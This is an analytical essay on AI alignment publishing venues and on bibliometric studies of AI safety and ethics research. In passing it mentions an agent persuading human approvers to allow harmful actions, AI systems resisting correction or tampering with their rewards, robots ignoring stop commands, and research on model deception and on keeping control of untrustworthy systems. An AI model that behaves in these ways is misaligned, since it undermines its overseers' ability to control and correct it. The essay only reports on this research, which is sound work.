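According to the Alignment Journal, a paper should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" would qualify. The editors especially welcome work that connects alignment with decision theory, game theory, learning theory, statistical physics, social choice or moral philosophy, including metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. They also want more negative results, such as impossibility proofs and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain.

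The editors reject some common kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers:

- descriptions of what researchers found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what models can do or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques that have no principle behind them and mainly improve performance
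- attacks and defences that ignore theory
- research agendas and opinion pieces without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without a deep synthesis

Under these rules, the editors would have sorted some of the best-known work from other venues in an unusual way. The table is a rough guess at how they would treat six examples.

| Work | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
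| "Corrigibility" | Send to reviewers | It states formal conditions and proves that a proposed solution fails one of them |
| Micha's work on people's ratings | Send to reviewers | It applies social choice theory to a training method |
| "AI Safety Gridworlds" | Reject | It is mainly a set of test environments |
| Chen and colleagues on backdoors | Reject | It presents a defence and tests how well it works |
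| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Unclear | It is an agenda, though it analyses several possible solutions |
| "Emergent Misalignment" | Unclear | It is a careful study of misalignment, but offers little theory |

The last case is difficult because the editors also welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. An editor could accept "Emergent Misalignment" as such a study or reject it as a test of what a model tends to do. Like *Nature*'s critical referee, the Alignment Journal's reviewers would probably ask for an explanation of the mechanism.

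### Against the trend towards experiments

AAAI's 2027 alignment track encourages the benchmark and dataset papers that the Alignment Journal rejects without review, though Hadfield-Menell helps run both venues. The journal also has a narrower scope. AAAI's 2026 call, which Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces, listed governance as a topic, but the journal is currently unlikely to review governance papers.

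The founders have a reasonable case for theory, because experimental results can go out of date quickly. Betley and colleagues found very different rates of hostile answers in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and no one can predict from either rate how a system with a different design will behave. A proof that holds for any agent of a certain kind will also hold for later agents of that kind.

But a proof is useful only if real systems meet its assumptions. "Corrigibility", for example, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and future systems may not do that. A journal that favours theorems could publish many correct results about agents that nobody builds. The editors' interest in experiments that test theoretical claims should help, if researchers write such papers.

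The journal's effect on research will also depend on who needs it. A theorist who already writes for the Alignment Forum gains a formal publication without changing methods, but a doctoral student who runs experiments would have to add a theoretical claim and may find it easier to submit to AAAI.

The Alignment Journal's editors accept a conference paper if the authors have extended it substantially, as the early proposal for an alignment journal had suggested, so researchers can publish in both venues. Adding proofs omitted from the conference version is not enough. Philosophers still have to choose between the Alignment Journal and a journal in their own discipline, and their departments may not yet know how much to value a publication in the Alignment Journal.

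### How much philosophy?

When the founders first announced the journal, a reader asked whether they would accept very speculative philosophy. He thought most of the important questions in alignment were philosophical and the field still lacked the basic concepts for answering them, so useful work might be unclear even to its author.

A member of the team called this a big question. He said the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor in that subject. He also thought publishing in fields with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight reputation for softness could harm it early on. Separate mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections might help but would be hard to get right. Still, he saw no point in founding a journal that excluded the work that mattered. He suggested that supporters of philosophy list papers that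 the journal ought to have been able to publish.

The scope the editors later announced settles part of this. It includes moral philosophy, and Lazar, a philosopher on the board, can judge such work. But an argument has to be precise enough that it could be shown to be wrong, and the exploratory work the reader had in mind would probably fail that requirement. Papers like Demski's fit better, since he turns a philosophical question about fair decision problems into definitions and theorems.

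This standard makes sense because reviewers can't easily check an argument that its author hasn't worked out yet. But it means someone has to do the vaguer thinking elsewhere first. Omohundro's 2008 argument about chess robots came eight years before Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave part of it a mathematical form, and the journal's editors might have asked him to resubmit it with a model.

### Opening to everyone

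The editors first invited selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open for submissions. The reviewer abstract is now called a review summary. The journal promises on its home page to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reports.

The Alignment Journal does not appear to have published an article yet, but its home page lists a paper under review, "Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents", about AI agents that work for long periods and need approval before they do anything consequential. If people have to approve every step, they become a bottleneck, and a sophisticated agent might persuade them to allow something harmful. If other AI agents give the approval instead, those agents may be misaligned too.

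## What the cases share and what publication counts show

The table compares the main venues founded between 2005 and 2026. The last column shows whether each venue's work became more technical after its first meeting or issue. A dash means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Venue | Founded | Founders' field | Money | Publication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics symposium | 2005 | Philosophy, computer science | AAAI, National Science Foundation | Technical report | Neither (met once) |
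| AGI conference | 2008 | AI | AAAI among the sponsors | Proceedings | – |
| AGI Impacts | 2012 | Philosophy | – | Journal special issue | Neither (met once) |
| FAT/ML, later FAccT | 2014 | Mainly computer science | Companies, foundations, fees, ACM | Archival since 2018 | Away from technical work |
| AAAI workshops on AI and ethics | 2015 | AI | AAAI; grants to many 2016 speakers | Workshop papers | Towards it, in 2016 |
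| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | 2016 | Machine learning | CSER among the sponsors | Workshop papers | Neither (technical from the start) |
| AIES | 2018 | AI, economics, law, philosophy | AAAI, ACM, companies, safety charities | Archival | Away from technical work |
| WAISE, SafeAI, AISafety | 2018–19 | Safety engineering, AI | – | Workshop proceedings | Neither (technical from the start) |
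| *AI and Ethics* | 2021 | Computing | Springer | Journal | – |
| AAAI alignment track | 2025 | AI | AAAI | Archival | Neither (technical from the start) |
| IASEAI | 2025 | AI | Future of Life Institute | Proceedings | Too early to tell |
| *Alignment Journal* | 2026 | Alignment theory | Charitable funds | Journal | Too early to tell |

Hardly any of these venues became more technical after opening, and most of the technical ones started that way. The exception is the AAAI workshop series, where researchers with Future of Life Institute grants filled an afternoon with technical talks in 2016. FAccT and AIES moved towards law and social science, although computer scientists had helped to found both.

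The founders' field predicts how a venue publishes better than it predicts how the venue changes. The philosophers behind AGI Impacts offered a journal issue, while most computer scientists who founded venues offered proceedings. The exceptions are the two journals. Two computing academics founded *AI and Ethics* mainly for discussion, and the founders of the *Alignment Journal* wanted theorems but distrusted conference reviewing.

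Donors don't seem to determine the direction of a venue's research either. The Future of Life Institute sponsored the first AIES, but papers on long-term safety became rarer there.

A dozen cases can suggest patterns like these, but they can't show how much research passed through the venues or whether different groups of people used different venues. Several teams have tried to measure both by counting papers.

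### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Their study appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026, so the association does publish a permanent record. They worked in five steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues: four large AI conferences, five venues for language technology, and AIES, FAccT and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.
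2. They kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".
3. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, removed papers that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442.
4. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A score of 1 made it a safety paper, 0 made it an ethics paper, and anything in between made it mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.
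5. They scored authors in the same way and linked those who had written together. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors.

Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%. Homophily is the share of links that join two people from the same group.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on safety, and Dev, Eve and Finn work on ethics. The safety researchers have all written papers with each other, which makes three links. Dev has written with Eve and with Finn, which makes two more. Carla has also written with Dev, which makes one link between the groups. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 83%.

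Whether that is high depends on what chance would produce. Six people form 15 possible pairs, and six of those pairs are in the same group, so random links would give a homophily of about 40%. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with chance in two ways. They shuffled the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times while keeping the links fixed, and they rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links. The real network was more divided than the random versions in both tests.

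### What the 83% leaves out

The small example also helps check the published figures. Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher (75%) stay within safety, and two of the three that involve an ethics researcher (67%) stay within ethics. The overall figure is higher than both because the link between Carla and Dev lowers both groups' percentages but is counted only once in the total.

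The real figures are 73.5% for safety, 68.2% for ethics and 83.1% overall. The percentages would be exactly these if, out of every 1,000 links, 469 were within safety, 362 were within ethics and 169 were between the two. That leaves no links for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, so they seem to have been either left out of the calculation or each assigned to safety or ethics.

Roytburg and Miller write that over four in five collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on one of the two subjects. The figures don't support that if half the authors have written on both. There is a real division among the people counted, since homophily would be about 51% by chance for two groups of these sizes. But the largest category in the network is people who fit neither side.

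The abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, but the table behind this claim counts authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowers the figure to 86.4%. In the small network, every path from Ana to Finn runs through Carla and Dev, and would still do so if everyone swapped subjects. Nearly all of the concentration comes from a few authors having a great many co-authors, rather than from who works on safety and who works on ethics.

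The distances between researchers are similarly ambiguous. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But ethics researchers are thinly connected even to each other, perhaps because they come from so many disciplines. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are within five links, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers.

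The keyword labels are another weakness. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that validates its method can count as mixed. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model was good at filtering out irrelevant papers, and human checkers agreed with over 90% of its decisions. But it didn't correct the scores, which still depend on the keywords.

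The study omits journals, preprints, and the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, whose proceedings were not yet complete. It also doesn't include a comparison with other specialties. Computer vision and language researchers may be just as separate as safety and ethics researchers, but people don't generally call that separation a schism.

### Growing more alike

Researchers can study the same problems without coauthoring papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from AIES and FAccT with 1,780 safety papers, most of which they collected from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The two sets have grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety abstracts have become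 more like the typical ethics abstract.

Ethics and safety researchers now both work on explaining models' decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though often for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants to know what the model is computing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may also be making everyone's prose more similar. Their ethics set includes every AIES paper, so it should contain Ryan Carey's 2018 paper on robots that ignore a command to stop. Still, the finding fits Roytburg and Miller's view that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

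Separate venues could be one of those barriers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two groups share a conference but talk past each other on separate panels. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint tracks with mixed review panels. But their data begin in 2020, two years after AIES and the independent FAccT conference started, so they can't show whether the venues divided the researchers or researchers who were already divided founded separate venues.

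### Where safety research grew

The best counts of growth come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a preprint. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven are large conferences on machine learning, general AI or language technology. The others are FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and algorithms.

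A cheap model first sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model then checked the safety and ethics papers more closely and removed those in which safety or ethics was only a side topic. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
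| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold, but the conferences nearly tripled in size. Safety's share of conference papers is a fairer measure, and it grew about 13-fold. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 while their share stayed fairly stable, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

About 97% of the safety papers appeared at the seven large conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. Most of the growth therefore took place at conferences not founded for safety research. The count excludes workshops and journals. It is unclear whether it includes AAAI's alignment track, but that track's 66 papers in 2025 would make little difference.

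Silva and Oduro checked the labels with a second language model. Its decisions about which papers to keep for closer reading matched the first model's in 98% of cases. Agreement was lower on whether safety or ethics was a paper's real aim, but the growth curve has the same shape whether or not papers are filtered by aim.

The definition of safety makes a bigger difference. Silva and Oduro count research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and put most work on the robustness of narrower systems under reliability. Of the 1,882 safety papers from "Mind the Gap" that they matched with papers in their own collection, they had classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Many of the "safety researchers" in Roytburg and Miller's network may therefore be robustness specialists with no particular interest in advanced AI.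 It would not be surprising if they seldom wrote with scholars of racial bias.

### Whose harm the papers study

Silva and Oduro counted papers to answer a question about race. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representative of all humanity. They ask whether safety researchers do the same when they decide which harms are catastrophes and which are merely bias.

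They derived three expectations and said what would count against each. They expected research on racial harm to stay out of the venues where safety research appears, safety researchers to rely on measurements of models instead of evidence from people, and authors to describe racial harm as an ethics problem even when a safety measure had caused it. They report that all three expectations held.

| Feature of the abstracts | Safety | Ethics |
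|---|---|---|
| Uses automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Includes a study of people | 1% | 11% |
| Draws on a system in use | 1% | 5% |
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 describe racial harm in safety terms. Researchers framed some of the others as ethics even though they found that a safety measure, filters for toxic language, harms speakers of African American English.

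Part of this follows from the coding rules. Silva and Oduro told the models to file social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge this and offer three measures they consider independent of the labels. One of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, isn't independent, because the rule had already moved some such papers to ethics. The vocabulary and venues of the 254 papers are better evidence.

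They attribute the pattern to the safety community's intellectual roots, which they trace to eugenics. Counts of abstracts can't test that explanation, because the numbers would look much the same if people who study racism simply submitted to the conferences whose reviewers know the subject. Under either explanation, a developer who reads only the safety papers will learn almost nothing about harm to Black users.

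### Little philosophy, and little catastrophe

Most of the safety papers are also not about catastrophes. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, account for 72% of them. Only 28 papers (1.3%) are mainly about deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or keeping control of an untrustworthy system. Researchers may publish more of this work as preprints and company reports, which the count leaves out.

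The number of papers on agent foundations, one of ODYSSEY's theoretical topics, was about the same in 2020 (6 of 34 safety papers) and 2025 (about 8 of 1,282). The topic's share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because experimental work grew.

An earlier review reached a similar picture by another route. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023, and added papers by following references from 11 influential works. They ended up with 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk, here from most to least common:

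- *Noise and outliers:* a system fails on flawed or unusual data.
- *Lack of monitoring:* nobody can see how it reaches its decisions.
- *Misspecification:* its designers misunderstood what it needed to do.
- *Lack of control:* it pursues goals that people do not share.
- *Unsafe exploration:* it causes harm while learning by trial and error.
- *Adversarial attacks:* someone deliberately misleads it.
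- *Changing conditions:* its surroundings stop resembling its training data.
- *Undesirable behaviour:* this includes resisting correction, tampering with its own rewards and threatening human survival.

The largest group of papers proposed algorithms and tested them. About 10% offered algorithms with proofs, often without experiments. A separate category of purely philosophical papers covered subjects such as value alignment and whether an AI system could be a legal person.

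Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that people are wrong to equate it with preventing extinction. Their search terms favoured this conclusion. They searched papers on AI or machine learning for "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data. They did exclude papers that gave no safety motive, but much of the literature on noise would probably exist even if nobody had worried about AI. The search also ended just before the steep growth of 2024 and excluded forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place.

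All these counts depend on how AI safety is defined, which people still dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) says that the simplest definition would cover any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but that safety researchers and organisations often talk in ways that conflict with it. If everyone adopted that definition, most FAccT papers would count as safety research, and much of the divide would disappear without anyone changing their research.

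### Forums, careers and donors

Conference papers are only part of how the safety community formed. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the community recruits people and produces knowledge. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods for deciding what is true. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future.

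They examine four activities: community-building through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these connect, they describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other members have posted on the forums, and never needs a conference in this account.

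Funders supported many of these activities. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for organisations, research and media projects that spread the community's ideas. The fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community remained strong. They argue that its members, who now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, influence how governments think about AI.

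The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, complained more broadly that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). The 2021 FAccT paper on the dangers of large language models is a partial counterexample.

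Other writers disagree about how much the community has achieved. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, accepts that the community is politically relevant, citing the section on AI risks in a US Senate working group's roadmap, but as his title indicates, he is less sure of its effect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* treats the separation from universities as a trade-off in which researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A reader on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, complained only that the introduction was hard to read and its main point hard to find.

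Ahmed and colleagues' account makes it harder to credit the venues with recruiting researchers. The imaginary student might later publish at a NeurIPS workshop, and a historian who looked only at the workshop would think it had recruited the student, when a campus group had done so years before.

### Separating a venue's effect from other causes

Safety research grew while donors spent more, companies opened new laboratories and language models improved. Of these, better models explain the published counts best. The steepest growth came at the large conferences in 2024, after chatbots had become popular. Research that requires a chatbot, such as red-teaming, multiplied, while theory that needs no model hardly grew, even though donors had supported both.

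The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, after the Future Fund ended in 2022, which suggests that the field did not depend on that one donor. This is only rough evidence about the effect of money, because other donors may have replaced the lost funding and companies were also hiring safety researchers.

A venue's effect would be easier to isolate if only some conferences changed their rules. AAAI opened its alignment track in 2025, so someone could compare it with similar conferences that had no such track. Suppose, for example, that safety papers rose from 3% to 8% of AAAI's programme, but from 4% to 7% elsewhere. The rise elsewhere presumably reflects better models, money and new laboratories, which affect every conference. The track's own effect would be

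(8 − 3) − (7 − 4) = 2 percentage points

Even those two points might consist of papers that would otherwise have gone to NeurIPS, so one would also have to check what their authors had written before.

Data on rejected applicants would be just as informative. People who narrowly missed a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015 wanted to do this research about as much as those who narrowly won one. If both groups were equally likely to be publishing safety research five years later, the money made little difference to their careers. Organisers have the records to make the same comparison with papers that a safety track narrowly accepted or rejected, though they would need to protect the authors' privacy.

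Comparing preprints with the accepted versions could show whether reviewers change how researchers work. If authors in AAAI's track regularly add an experiment during review, the comparison will show it. It would miss authors who know the criteria and run the experiment before they submit. The *Alignment Journal* may help identify these authors, because it rejects the benchmark papers that AAAI encourages. A researcher who sends a theorem to the journal and a dataset to AAAI is evidently taking each venue's criteria into account.

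None of these counts include data on authors' employers, which is needed to measure the effect of new laboratories. It would help to know how many of the 1,282 safety papers from 2025 have an author at an AI company, and whether those authors had worked on safety before the company hired them.

These comparisons all cover years when the field was already growing. A small workshop may matter more before that growth, by keeping a few people working on a problem until others take an interest. The 34 safety papers from 2020 are few enough to check by hand. Someone could count how many of their authors had attended the safety workshops of 2015 to 2019, and how many of the later papers build on theirs.
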